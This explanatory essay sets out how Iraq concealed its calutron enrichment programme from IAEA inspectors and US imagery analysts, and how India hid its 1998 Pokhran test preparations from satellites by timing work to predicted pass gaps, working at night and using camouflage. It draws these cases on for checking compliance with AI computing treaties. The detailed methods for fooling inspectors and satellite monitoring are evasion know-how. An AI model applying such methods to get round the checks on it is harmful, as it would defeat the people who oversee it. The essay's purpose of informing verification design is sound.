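# How states hid nuclear weapons programmes from satellites and inspectors, and what would carry over to AI computing

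## How secret weapons programmes are looked for

Most states have promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, never to build nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and forbids such weapons to every other member. Iraq, Syria and Iran were all members when they hid nuclear work. India, which never joined, hid its preparations for nuclear tests. Those looking for hidden activity were intelligence agencies, which had satellites and informants, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body in Vienna that checks civilian nuclear activity.

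Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses the nuclear record to examine how states could check one another's compliance with an agreement on artificial intelligence. The largest AI systems depend on thousands of specialised chips, and a state evading limits on such systems would have to hide the buildings that house and power the chips. Whether it could borrow methods from secret nuclear programmes depends on what there was to find in those programmes and how others searched for it.

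### Two routes to bomb material

The US Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on technical questions, judged in *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993) that making the explosive material is the hardest part of building a bomb and, short of a test, the most visible. Designing and assembling the weapon leaves much less to see, so searchers concentrate on the plants that produce the highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

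Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same chemically but weighs about 1 per cent more. Enrichment uses this difference in weight to separate the two. Uranium counts as highly enriched when it is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, though weapon designers want closer to 90 per cent.

A calutron separates uranium isotopes by firing a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, where the lighter ions curve more tightly and land in a separate collector. Two or three passes are enough to reach weapon grade, but each machine processes very little uranium. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the wartime American machines each yielded about a third of a gram of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, one machine would need about 200 years to collect 25 kilograms, the amount the IAEA treats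 as enough for a bomb. A calutron plant therefore needs several large halls, hundreds of magnets and a power supply on the scale of heavy industry.

Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. The gain at each barrier is so small that a plant needs 3,500 to 4,000 stages and an enormous building to hold them. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered forty-four acres under a single roof and employed some 12,000 people at its peak (Kemp 2014, *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*).

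The gas centrifuge made it possible to enrich uranium for a bomb in a small building. It is a fast-spinning cylinder that throws the heavier molecules towards its wall, and 40 to 90 stages of centrifuges are enough. Kemp estimates that a plant able to supply one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria. *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* gives a similar estimate of about 1,000 machines of a Pakistani design in some 500 square metres, a little more than a basketball court. From the street, such a plant would look like an ordinary light-industrial building. Searching by size would have found Oak Ridge at once, but would be of very little use for finding a plant this small.

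Plutonium requires a different kind of plant, a nuclear reactor, where it forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reactor makes roughly one gram a day for every megawatt of heat it produces, so a small 30-megawatt reactor would make about 10 kilograms in a year. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb. If the reactor uses graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons, it can run on natural uranium, and the builders don't need to enrich any. The reactor sits in a thickly shielded hall and needs a way to release heat into a river or the air.

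The state then needs a reprocessing plant to dissolve the spent fuel and extract the plutonium. The fuel is so radioactive that workers have to do this by remote control, behind heavy shielding. But the plant does not have to be large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2004) argued that small, covert reprocessing and enrichment plants had become far easier to build and run than experts had claimed 25 years earlier.

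### Signature, denial and deception

A signature is an observable feature that indicates what a facility does. For example, a cooling tower beside an isolated, windowless building suggests that something inside produces a lot of heat. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Introduction and Summary* (1993) used the word more broadly, for any indicator tied to the development, production, deployment or use of a weapon. By that definition, a shipping invoice can also be a signature.

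Denial means keeping an observer from seeing something, as when soldiers cover a mobile missile with a net. Deception means leading an observer to believe something false, as when a buyer tells a foreign supplier that vacuum pumps for an enrichment plant are going to a dairy. *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, by Bowen, Dover and Goodman, gives real-world examples of both, including underground plants, sites with a plausible civilian use, front companies and false declarations about where goods will end up. A single wall can do both, since it blocks the view and its windows and loading doors can be chosen to mislead observers about what is behind it.

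Baker recounts that treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union banned each country from interfering with the satellites the other used to check on it, and from deliberately hiding things from them, for example by putting nets over missiles. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such clause. A member can put a roof over a nuclear site without breaking any rule, as long as it declares what is under the roof.

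### What satellites can see

Optical satellites take photographs in ordinary light. The best commercial ones can distinguish objects about 30 centimetres across, which is enough to count vehicles, follow a trench from a river to a building, or work out the height of a structure from its shadow. They need daylight and a clear sky. They are most useful during construction, before the roof hides the foundations and interior.

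Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that surfaces give off, so they work at night. A warm roof or a plume of warm water in a river can show that a plant is running, which a photograph often cannot. But thermal images are much coarser than photographs, with each pixel covering several metres of ground at best and often tens of metres, and cloud blocks both. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a state with a secret plutonium reactor might feel driven to put it underground and disguise its heat to avoid such surveillance. A centrifuge plant has little heat to disguise, because it gives off only about as much per square metre as a restaurant.

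Radar satellites send down microwave pulses and build an image from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Metal and hard edges show up well. By comparing passes over the same spot, analysts can also measure the ground rising or sinking by centimetres, sometimes less, which may be a sign of tunnelling. The images have no colour, look strange to an untrained eye, and do not show the inside of a building.

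All three kinds can view a given place only intermittently because of their orbits. An imaging satellite a few hundred kilometres up circles the Earth in about an hour and a half while the Earth turns beneath it, so a single satellite gets a useful view of any given place perhaps once a day or once in several days. It misses anything that begins and ends within this interval, called the revisit time, and because orbits are regular, people on the ground can work out when the next pass is due. More satellites shorten the interval, but a week of cloud can lengthen it again for optical satellites.

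Analysts also have to examine the satellite images. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), and it carried out inspections in 191 states that year. That averages about fifteen images per state, though they were surely not spread evenly. National intelligence agencies have far more to examine. Software that flags changes between images reduces the work, but someone must still decide which changes matter. In practice, analysts spend their time on places they already suspect, and a site that nobody suspects can go unnoticed in archived images for years.

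Satellites are good at spotting new construction, but it is much harder to judge from images of a building's exterior how much nuclear material is produced inside. The IAEA now relies mainly on satellite imagery to monitor North Korea, where it has had no access since the government expelled its inspectors in 2009. In November 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that the country had built an extension to its enrichment plant at Yongbyon and was continuing to expand its production of weapons-grade material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

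### Inspectors before 1991

Inspectors can enter a building if the state has declared it. Each member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that has no nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which obliges it to declare its nuclear material and facilities and to let inspectors in. Like auditors, the inspectors check the operator's accounts of every batch of uranium and plutonium by counting, weighing and sampling the material. They also seal containers and leave cameras running between visits.

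According to NTI's *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020), IAEA inspectors had to be able to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of material before the state could turn it into a weapon. That meant within a month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium ready for use, three months for spent reactor fuel, which still needs reprocessing, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

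This was a careful system for catching theft from known stores, but it had almost no way of finding unknown ones. Before 1991, according to NTI, the agency had no procedures for detecting a wholly undeclared programme without obvious links to declared facilities. It could in principle demand a "special inspection" elsewhere in a country, but it had no information about where to go. After the Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq, a treaty member whose declared sites the agency had been inspecting, had a large secret weapons programme. The IAEA later wrote in its Bulletin that some states had strongly suspected Iraq but that none had disclosed their suspicions.

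### What changed after Iraq

In February 1992 the IAEA's governing board reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections at any location in a state with a full safeguards agreement. It also took up proposals for earlier notice of new facilities, which led to Modified Code 3.1, a rule that requires a state to report a plant as soon as it decides to build one. A year later the agency tried to use its special inspection right in North Korea, where it had found evidence of undeclared plutonium and wanted to see what looked like waste stores. North Korea refused. The board declared it in breach of its agreement, but the agency cannot force entry and can only refer such cases to the UN Security Council.

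Environmental sampling has proved more practical. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, or collect soil, and laboratories look for microscopic particles of nuclear material and measure their isotopes. Handling uranium or plutonium releases these particles, which cling to walls, ducts and equipment. If a state says that a plant enriches uranium to 5 per cent and inspectors find particles enriched to 60 per cent, the state has to explain the difference. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1995 that environmental monitoring could greatly improve the detection of illicit work at known sites, and could significantly raise the chances of finding unknown ones. The second conclusion was less certain, at least for centrifuge plants. Most of the pipework in these plants runs below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas escapes, and there is nothing to detect beyond a few kilometres.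 Inspectors therefore need to know roughly where a hidden centrifuge plant is before they can find it by sampling.

Tips about hidden nuclear activity usually come from governments. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) states that the agency is not an intelligence organisation and that its chances of finding hidden activity depend heavily on whether member states share what they know. Since the early 1990s the agency has accepted such tips and weighed them against trade records, published research and commercial imagery. The practice is contentious because the governments that supply information have their own motives. They also make mistakes, so a tip is most useful when an inspector can go and check it. Bowen and colleagues, introducing a set of historical studies, report that the United States has more often been wrong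 than right in predicting when a country might acquire a nuclear capability. Governments have both underestimated and overestimated weapons programmes. The American and British assessments of Iraq in 2002 and 2003, for example, described programmes that did not exist.

The Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997, makes such checks easier. It supplements a state's safeguards agreement, obliges the state to declare much more about its nuclear activities, and gives inspectors access to places beyond the declared facilities. It is voluntary, and of the 191 states that the IAEA counted with safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, 144 also had a protocol. Even with a protocol, the agency needs time before it will vouch for a whole country. According to a 2026 EU statement to the board, it had done so for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others. Some governments prefer more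 limited inspections. The safeguards text that Saudi Arabia and the United States submitted in 2026 allows inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, as was the arrangement before 1991.

Baker finds no known major failure of the system where the protocol is in force, and several failures of the weaker system that preceded it. This comparison favours the protocol, but it includes only failures that have been discovered, and a state planning to cheat may decline to sign.

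### Existence, purpose and timing

A state can hide only some of the facts about a secret site. It can try to hide that the site exists, so that nobody points a camera at it. It can leave the building in view and hide its purpose. Or it can let others know both and hide only when something will happen there, such as the date of a test.

To find a site whose existence is secret, searchers have to look widely, using imagery of whole regions, records of suspicious purchases, or an informant who knows about the site. Larger sites are easier to find, so small centrifuge plants made the search much harder.

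A building's purpose can be hidden even when the building is very large. According to Bowen and colleagues, analysts can often locate the buildings of a weapons programme and infer something from their size, layout and history, but still have to find out what happens inside. A swipe sample, a photograph taken during construction or an informant might reveal this, but more photographs of the same roof will not.

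Detecting secret work in time depends on how often the watchers look and how quickly they analyse what they collect. Even if they know every building at a test range, the crew there can finish its work before anyone notices if the satellite passes only every third day, or if an analyst doesn't open Monday's image until Wednesday.

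## Iraq's calutron programme before 1991

Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s cost billions of dollars and employed some 20,000 people. Its largest effort went into the calutron, a machine that Western analysts regarded as obsolete.

### How a calutron works

Operators start with uranium tetrachloride, a solid, and heat it into a vapour. An electric discharge knocks an electron off the uranium atoms, which leaves them positively charged, and a high voltage then pulls these ions out as a beam. The beam enters a vacuum chamber between the poles of a large magnet and bends into a half circle. The radius of the half circle is

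r = √(2mV/q) / B

where m is the mass of the ion, q its charge, V the voltage and B the strength of the magnetic field. Only m differs between the two isotopes, so the radius grows with the square root of the mass. The difference in mass is so small that the path of uranium-235 is only about 0.6 per cent tighter. In Iraq's larger production machine, with a beam radius of 120 centimetres, the two beams would land about 15 millimetres apart, in separate pockets.

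In *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, Albright (1997) draws on his part in the inspections and on Iraqi progress reports that inspectors had seized. He calculates that one of these calutrons, working as designed, would have collected about 2 kilograms of uranium a month, of which only 14 grams would have been uranium-235. Seventy of them would have collected almost 12 kilograms of uranium-235 in a year. A stronger beam would collect more uranium, but it would also spread more because its ions repel each other, so builders add machines instead.

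Much of the uranium also misses the pockets and coats the inside of the chamber. Between runs, workers have to open the machine, take out the lining and wash the uranium off with chemicals. In its plans, Iraq expected its large machines to collect uranium for only 55 per cent of each run.

### Why Iraq chose an old method

American calutrons enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The United States soon switched to gaseous diffusion, which was cheaper, and declassified much of the calutron design.

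In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor that Iraq was about to start up. Kay (1993), who led three of the IAEA's inspections in Iraq, said in a talk that the Iraqi government then debated whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The scientists wanted to leave, but the diplomats wanted to stay because leaving would attract attention. Saddam Hussein asked Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who came to lead the secret programme, whether membership would hinder it. Jaffar said it would not, and Iraq stayed in the treaty.

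Later that year, according to Albright, Iraqi scientists compared enrichment methods and ranked the calutron first. The physics had been openly published, the software and main equipment were not on export control lists, and Iraqi workshops could build the prototypes themselves. A calutron is also large and stationary, which suited engineers with little experience better than a fast-spinning centrifuge. If one machine broke down, the others could keep running. The drawbacks they listed were years of development, high cost, a large workforce and inefficient use of uranium. They ranked gaseous diffusion second, partly because it could supply slightly enriched uranium, which could more than double the calutrons' output. They judged the centrifuge too difficult for the time being.

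So Iraq had sound engineering reasons for choosing the calutron, apart from secrecy. Few people abroad happened to be looking for one. Kay blamed what he called mirror imaging, which is assuming that another country will build a weapon the way one's own country does. Some inspectors made the same assumption even after the war. One, from an American weapons laboratory, told Kay that Al-Athir, Iraq's main bomb design site, could not be a weapons site because its rooms did not meet American workplace safety standards.

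At least one outsider, Gsponer, says in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq meant to use calutrons, but he did not write up his reasoning until 1995.

### Tuwaitha, Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat

The fullest account of what Iraq built is the IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997), a consolidated report to the UN Security Council. It gives these figures for the three calutron sites.

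| Site | Plan | State in January 1991 | Enriched uranium produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuwaitha, near Baghdad | Research and prototypes | Four larger prototypes running, with smaller test machines | 640 g, averaging 7.2% uranium-235 |
| Tarmiya, north of Baghdad | 70 large and 20 small machines, making 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year | Eight large machines, partly working | 685 g, averaging 3% |
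| Ash Sharqat, about 200 km north-west of Baghdad | The same as Tarmiya | Buildings about 80% complete, no calutrons | None |

Iraqi scientists first separated uranium isotopes in January 1986 at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre that Iraq had declared to the IAEA. In 1989 they produced a few grams of uranium enriched above 20 per cent, including a speck above 40 per cent. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi official, told Albright that this was a trick to quieten critics of Jaffar, whose programme was well behind schedule. The production records support Hamza's account, because they show a single burst of highly enriched uranium and none afterwards.

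At Tarmiya the large machines were to enrich natural uranium to about 20 per cent and the small ones were to take it on to 93 per cent. A Yugoslav firm signed a contract in April 1987 to put up a few tens of buildings for about $110 million. Iraq installed the first eight large machines between February and September 1990, and they worked badly. Their ion sources failed, and the beams rarely reached the planned strength. The IAEA puts their output at a fifth of the design value for both quantity and enrichment. The two shortfalls multiply, so Tarmiya was collecting only about 4 per cent of the uranium-235 it should have. Albright's figure for its best month, November 1990, is about 5 per cent. (He gives the average enrichment at Tarmiya as 4 per cent, where the IAEA has 3.)

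Tuwaitha and Tarmiya together had produced uranium containing about 70 grams of uranium-235, against the 25 kilograms needed for a bomb.

Estimates differ on how long Iraq would have needed to make up the difference. The IAEA judged in 1997 that Iraq had been close to success, or well on the way to it, in making highly enriched uranium with calutrons. Albright thinks Tarmiya could not have made its first 15 kilograms before mid-1993 from natural uranium, or before 1992 from uranium already slightly enriched, and that it would probably have taken at least a year or two longer. The monthly progress reports support his view, because they list the same faults repeatedly.

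In late 1987, Iraq decided to build a second plant at Ash Sharqat, using only Iraqi builders, who followed Tarmiya's plans with small changes. Albright sees it as insurance, because an enemy might find and destroy one plant but miss the other, especially if no foreign contractor had worked there. But Ash Sharqat was remote, housing was scarce, and Iraq didn't have enough trained people even for Tarmiya, so in early 1990 the managers decided to finish Tarmiya first. Because the plants shared a design, anyone who understood one could also recognise the other from the air.

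### How Iraq hid the programme

Iraq hid its prototype calutrons at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors already visited. Kay said that the inspectors went there twice a year and inspected three places, all within 100 metres of each other, while some 80 other buildings stood on the same site. The prototypes were in two of those, buildings 80 and 85. The inspectors never asked to enter any of the other buildings. Kay thought they had the right to do so and that even a refusal would have been informative. By then he was a harsh critic of the IAEA, his former employer, but he also blamed the United States for not sharing what it knew with the agency.

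The programme's managers called it Petrochemical Project 3, or PC-3. Iraq had a real petrochemical industry, which made large orders for industrial equipment look normal. The uranium plant at Al Jesira, near Mosul, was code-named "wax factory". Officials later issued a brochure describing Al-Athir, the bomb design site, as a centre for materials research.

Buyers avoided ordering anything whose purpose was obvious. According to Kay, they would buy the parts of an instrument from three different countries and assemble it in Iraq. Each large calutron needed iron magnet poles 4.5 metres across. *Deception Activities*, a compilation by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how Iraq ordered these from a European foundry as unfinished castings and machined them itself. A foundry asked for plain iron discs would have little reason to suspect they were for enriching uranium. Until 1988,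 the war with Iran also gave Iraq a plausible reason to import a great deal of machinery.

The managers of PC-3 told the IAEA that they had refused offers of foreign technical help because the risk of infiltration outweighed the benefit. In 1991, according to the UN, inspectors visited the Iraqi engineering works that had made calutron parts and judged the works capable of producing the quantities Iraq had declared, which fits the managers' account. Iraq's hiring of a Yugoslav firm to build Tarmiya fits it less well. Iraqi officials also told the IAEA at first that the country's intelligence service had played no part in secret purchasing. When inspectors produced documents, the officials said its role had been so small that they had forgotten it.

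Tarmiya was too large to hide, so Iraq concealed what the plant was for. It had no security fence or anti-aircraft guns, and didn't need them because it lay deep inside a military zone that kept the public out. Iraq also built a facility there to wash uranium off the calutron parts, with triple filters to stop any trace from escaping into the air. The recovery buildings were still unfinished when the war began.

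Calutrons use far more electricity than centrifuges, and photo interpreters look for power lines, so Iraq buried the lines to its calutron plant at Tarmiya. Accounts differ on how far the buried cable ran. Albright puts the substation about half a kilometre from the plant, while FAS describes a 30-kilovolt cable from a 150-megawatt substation several kilometres away. Kay spoke of 150 megawatts running 25 kilometres underground. Thirty kilovolts is a low voltage for sending 150 megawatts 25 kilometres, so the shorter distances are more likely. If Albright is right, the substation was visible near the plant, and the buried cable hid only the connection between them.

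Kay believed that Iraq knew what the image interpreters looked for. During Iraq's war with Iran, the United States had shared satellite intelligence with Baghdad, from which the Iraqis could work out how the Americans had collected it. Kay also thought that secrets that Christopher Boyce, an American, had sold to the Soviet Union had reached Iraq, though he did not say how. The shared intelligence is the simpler explanation and would have been enough on its own.

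These measures worked. Before the war, American intelligence had a weak report from a human source that Tarmiya might be a nuclear site. According to Kay, the interpreters examined the images and rejected the idea because they could see no fence, air defences or power supply. They took it for another of the industrial complexes around Baghdad. All three were reasonable things to look for, but they would also have been missing from the images if Iraq was hiding the plant.

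### How it came out

When the coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, it knew of very few of the country's nuclear sites. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's study of the campaign, reports that the target list of 16 January included two nuclear sites and that inspectors eventually found more than twenty.

The earliest physical clue reportedly came from the clothes of foreigners whom Iraq had held as human shields at Tuwaitha in 1990. After their release, American laboratories are said to have found particles of calutron-enriched uranium on their clothes. This account is less firmly documented than what followed.

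During the air war, a pilot dropped leftover bombs on Tarmiya, which was on a secondary target list. Nobody photographed the damage for 48 hours. Kay recalled that the pictures showed five huge cranes, more than a hundred people and objects like "giant frisbees" being pulled from the wreckage. The analysts did not know what the discs were, and the military bombed the site again without waiting for an explanation. The discs were almost certainly the iron poles of the calutron magnets, which IAEA inspectors later found and examined.

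After the war, a defector explained the basics of the calutron process to the inspectors. He had faked his own death on the road to Mosul before leaving Iraq. Kay said that a journalist published the story within two months and that the regime then killed the defector's family, down to second cousins. He said this was why so few of the programme's 20,000 people had ever talked. Iraqi files that the inspectors seized showed that 85 per cent of defectors had never approached a Western government.

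Under the ceasefire terms that the UN Security Council set on 3 April 1991, Iraq had to declare all its nuclear material and facilities and open them to the IAEA. On 18 April it declared that it had no such facilities. On 27 April it listed the material that the agency already knew about, as well as 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium extraction plant at Al-Qaim. It left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Al Jesira, Al-Athir and the centrifuge sites.

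The inspections began on 15 May. The first team, which had 34 members according to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991), visited Tarmiya as well as the declared sites. Iraqi crews had already removed the calutron equipment.

Kay led the second team, which arrived on 22 June and visited several places at short notice, including an army barracks at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad. The UN records that guards turned the inspectors away on 23 and 25 June. When they got in on 26 June, the equipment had gone. On 28 June the team reached another military site, at Falluja, as lorries loaded with equipment were leaving. Inspectors photographed the lorries while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The Iraqis ignored Kay's order that nothing should move until the inspection was over. The IAEA later reported that the team had concluded from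 this and other evidence that Iraq was running an undeclared calutron programme.

A senior UN delegation flew to Baghdad on 30 June. At about the same time, Iraq set up a government committee, partly to limit the consequences of having broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment programmes, using calutrons, centrifuges and a chemical process, but still maintained that it had kept to the treaty. The IAEA's board declared Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement on 18 July.

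Iraq admitted most about the calutrons, which the inspectors had photographed. It still denied that Al-Athir was a weapons site and concealed where its engineers had developed the centrifuges. In September an inspection team in Baghdad found a large cache of PC-3 documents. Iraqi officials seized most of them back, held them for about six hours and removed everything on weapon design that they could find. They then kept the inspectors in a car park for four days. The team still left with papers that proved Al-Athir was a weapons site, and with the progress reports that Albright used to work out how poorly the calutrons had run.

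### What Iraq moved and buried in 1991

Iraq had begun dispersing equipment before the first inspection. In early 1991, PC-3 staff handed it over to the Special Guard, a security force. Six years later, Iraq produced a 62-page document listing the equipment. According to the IAEA, Iraq collected about 70 per cent of the listed items from dumps and stores after the confrontation in June and presented them for inspection.

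At Al Jesira, crews removed all the nuclear material. They pumped 2,500 cubic metres of liquid waste containing uranium into a petrol storage tank some 30 kilometres away, and dug up contaminated pipes and buried them elsewhere. Staff also dissolved nearly all their machined and cast uranium pieces in nitric acid to destroy evidence that they had been learning to shape the metal.

Inspectors were still digging in 1997, when they searched two sites south of Lake Tharthar with underground detection equipment and recovered parts from the centrifuge and gaseous diffusion programmes. Most of the parts were wrecked, as Iraq had said, but a large number of expensive corrosion-resistant valves were almost as good as new. In a burial ground by the fire station at Tuwaitha, inspectors found much less calutron equipment than Iraq claimed to have put there. At a liquid nitrogen plant, they found a few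 calutron parts that Iraq had not declared.

Large equipment was harder to hide than small items. Moving a magnet pole that was 4.5 metres across took cranes and heavy lorries, which satellites or inspectors could photograph, but centrifuge parts and papers fit in a van. The Iraqis also kept no written or photographic record of the weapons and equipment they secretly destroyed that summer because, they told the Security Council in 1997, they had not expected to have to prove it. Without those records, the IAEA could not rule out that small items had survived. In 2002, American and British intelligence overestimated what Iraq had, as Bowen and colleagues describe.

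### Hussein Kamel's defection

On 7 August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan. He had run the ministry in charge of the weapons programmes, and Iraq's government evidently expected him to reveal what he knew. Within five days the government invited the IAEA to Baghdad.

On 17 August 1995, Iraqi officials admitted to a crash programme that four years of inspections had missed. In August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's leaders had ordered scientists to extract the highly enriched uranium from the country's research reactor fuel and make a bomb from it, within six months by Albright's account. The fuel came from France and Russia, was under IAEA safeguards, and had contained nearly 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before use. Inspectors checked it on 19 and 20 November 1990, while the preparations were under way, and later accounted for all of it,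 but these checks did not reveal the plan. The IAEA found that Iraq was able to start extracting the uranium by January 1991, when bombing stopped the work.

Iraq also conceded that it had built Al-Athir to design and produce nuclear weapons, and that the headquarters of its centrifuge programme had been at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad, since 1987. It had previously told inspectors that the centrifuge work was done at Tuwaitha. It handed over 17 tonnes of high-strength steel and enough carbon fibre for more than a thousand centrifuges. The defection revealed far more about centrifuges and bomb design than about calutrons, most of which the inspectors had uncovered by the end of 1991.

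On 20 August, Iraqi officials led inspectors to a chicken farm that they said belonged to Kamel's family. A locked shed there held boxes of documents totalling more than half a million pages, most of them on the nuclear programme. The officials claimed that Kamel had hidden the documents without the government's knowledge. According to FAS, the UN inspectors had aerial images that showed nothing stored at the farm before Kamel left the country, and a delivery of shipping containers the day after he left.

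## India's nuclear test preparations at Pokhran, 1995 and 1998

India had less to hide than Iraq. Foreign governments already knew where its test site was, because it had set off a nuclear device in 1974 at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. India only needed to keep the date of its next test secret. It failed in 1995 and succeeded in 1998, at the same site and against the same kinds of satellite.

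To prepare an underground test, engineers dig a shaft, lower the device into it, run cables from the device to measuring instruments, and fill the shaft with sand and earth to contain the blast. An observer overhead might see cables, heaps of earth, lorries and more people than usual.

### The photograph of December 1995

Prime Minister Narasimha Rao authorised preparations for a nuclear test in 1995, and American analysts noticed them late that year. Burr (2013) published declassified emails and telegrams written in the following weeks, from the files of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

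The emails show that the analysts were often unsure what they were looking at. On 12 December they were watching at least two places on the range, one where the Indians had rearranged some cables and another where many people had gathered. The next day, one thick cable seemed to have become two thinner ones joined together. By 15 December the cables looked different again, possibly only because the satellite had photographed them from another angle, and one analyst called the picture "clear as mud". The analysts also saw what was probably a satellite television truck, though it may have been a link for encrypted messages.

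On 10 December, before it had an explanation for the cables, the State Department ordered a démarche, a formal diplomatic protest. Within a few days the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, met Rao's principal secretary, showed him a satellite photograph of the test site and warned him that a test would backfire. President Clinton telephoned Rao. The State Department wanted to keep all this quiet, but The New York Times published the story on 15 December.

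India did not test. The protest may not have been the only reason, because Rao was ambivalent about nuclear weapons. A State Department analyst wrote in January 1996 that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare a test and then not authorise it.

India also learned from the photograph what American satellites could see at Pokhran. Clark (2021) writes in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* that the ambassador's imagery showed vehicles and test equipment being moved, and that India used this knowledge to plan its concealment in 1998. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who reviewed the American failure that year, largely agreed. In a news conference transcribed by the CIA (1998), he said that the disclosures, some from the ambassador and some from the press, had probably hurt the United States "a little bit". He still thought the United States had been right to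 use the intelligence, because doing so had probably averted a test.

### When a satellite is overhead

A satellite's passes can be predicted days ahead, unless its operators fire its engine. Amateurs have tracked American spy satellites for decades with little more than binoculars and stopwatches. A week after the 1998 tests, Thomson (1998), in *India evaded sypsats?*, used orbits available online to calculate when five of these satellites had been in view of Pokhran. Three were KH-11s, which take photographs and infrared images, and two were Lacrosse radar satellites.

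The five satellites each circled the Earth between 14.5 and 14.8 times a day, or about once every 98 minutes. The Earth turns about 24.5 degrees east during one orbit, so at Pokhran's latitude each ground track lies some 2,400 kilometres west of the one before. A satellite that passes directly over Pokhran is above Saudi Arabia one orbit later. About twelve hours after the first pass, the Earth's rotation has brought Pokhran under the other side of the orbit, and the satellite passes over it again. Each satellite usually had one or two passes in each half of the day.

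A satellite pass lasted between 7 and 17 minutes. On 11 May 1998, USA 116 came within 285 kilometres of Pokhran and was in view for 7 minutes, while USA 129 came no closer than about 1,200 kilometres and was in view for 17.

From 6 to 10 May the five satellites made between 13 and 15 passes a day. Photographic satellites made only four or five of these passes in daylight, all between about 9 a.m. and 2.15 p.m. On many passes the satellite was so low on the horizon that its cameras would have viewed the site at a steep slant. If a good view requires the satellite to reach at least 30 degrees above the horizon, two or three daylight passes a day provided one.

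These are the passes around the tests on 11 May. Thomson's local times are half an hour slow, which the table corrects.

| Indian time | Satellite | Minutes in view | Highest point above the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:04 | Lacrosse 3 (radar) | 12 | 77° |
| 09:55 | USA 129 (photographic) | 17 | 54° |
| 10:27 | Lacrosse 2 (radar) | 13 | 56° |
| 10:34 | USA 86 (photographic) | 12 | 29° |
| 11:33 | USA 129 (photographic) | 14 | 20° |
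| 12:12 | USA 86 (photographic) | 11 | 17° |
| 13:51 | USA 116 (photographic) | 7 | 66° |
| 15:44 | *Three devices explode* | | |
| 18:15 | Lacrosse 3 (radar) | 13 | 86° |

USA 116 passed out of view at about 13:58, and the next satellite on Thomson's list, a radar satellite, did not appear until 18:15, 4.3 hours later. The explosions came an hour and three-quarters into this gap, which left the crew two and a half hours to tidy up before the radar satellite arrived. No photographic satellite would pass in daylight until the next morning.

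Thomson counted a photographic satellite as in view when it was at least 10 degrees above the horizon, and a radar satellite when it was at least 30. He guessed that the Indians would need at least three hours to do anything significant, though they could do smaller jobs in less. He acknowledged that he had not checked the weather, and that amateurs had lost track of some American satellites, which might have been filling the gaps.

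The gap shows that India could have timed the explosions to avoid the satellites, but it is weak evidence that India did so. Gaps of more than three hours took up about ten hours of that day, so an explosion at a random time would have had about a 40% chance of falling in one.

### What India did in 1998

Atal Bihari Vajpayee became prime minister in March 1998, leading a coalition headed by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party that had promised to "induct" nuclear weapons. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state* (2001), his scientists told him on 9 April that they could test 30 days after a decision. They chose 11 May because India's president, who did not know about the plan, was due to be abroad until 10 May. The date also allowed Rajagopala Chidambaram, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, to attend his daughter's wedding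 on 27 April, where people would have noticed his absence.

George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told members of Congress that India had chosen to test in a season of sandstorms to blind the satellites (Diamond, 1998, *India able to evade satellites*). Dust may well have helped, but the scientists' 30 days and the president's travels explain the date without it, and dust does not stop radar.

The best-documented measures are those taken at the test site, which Clark's footnotes trace to a New York Times report of 25 May 1998, two weeks after the tests. Crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its old parking place by dawn, so an analyst comparing two daytime photographs would see a bulldozer in the same spot and conclude that nobody had used it. The crews hung camouflage netting over the shafts and hid the cables under sand and native plants. Nuclear Weapon Archive adds that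 army engineers shaped their sand piles to match the nearby wind-formed dunes.

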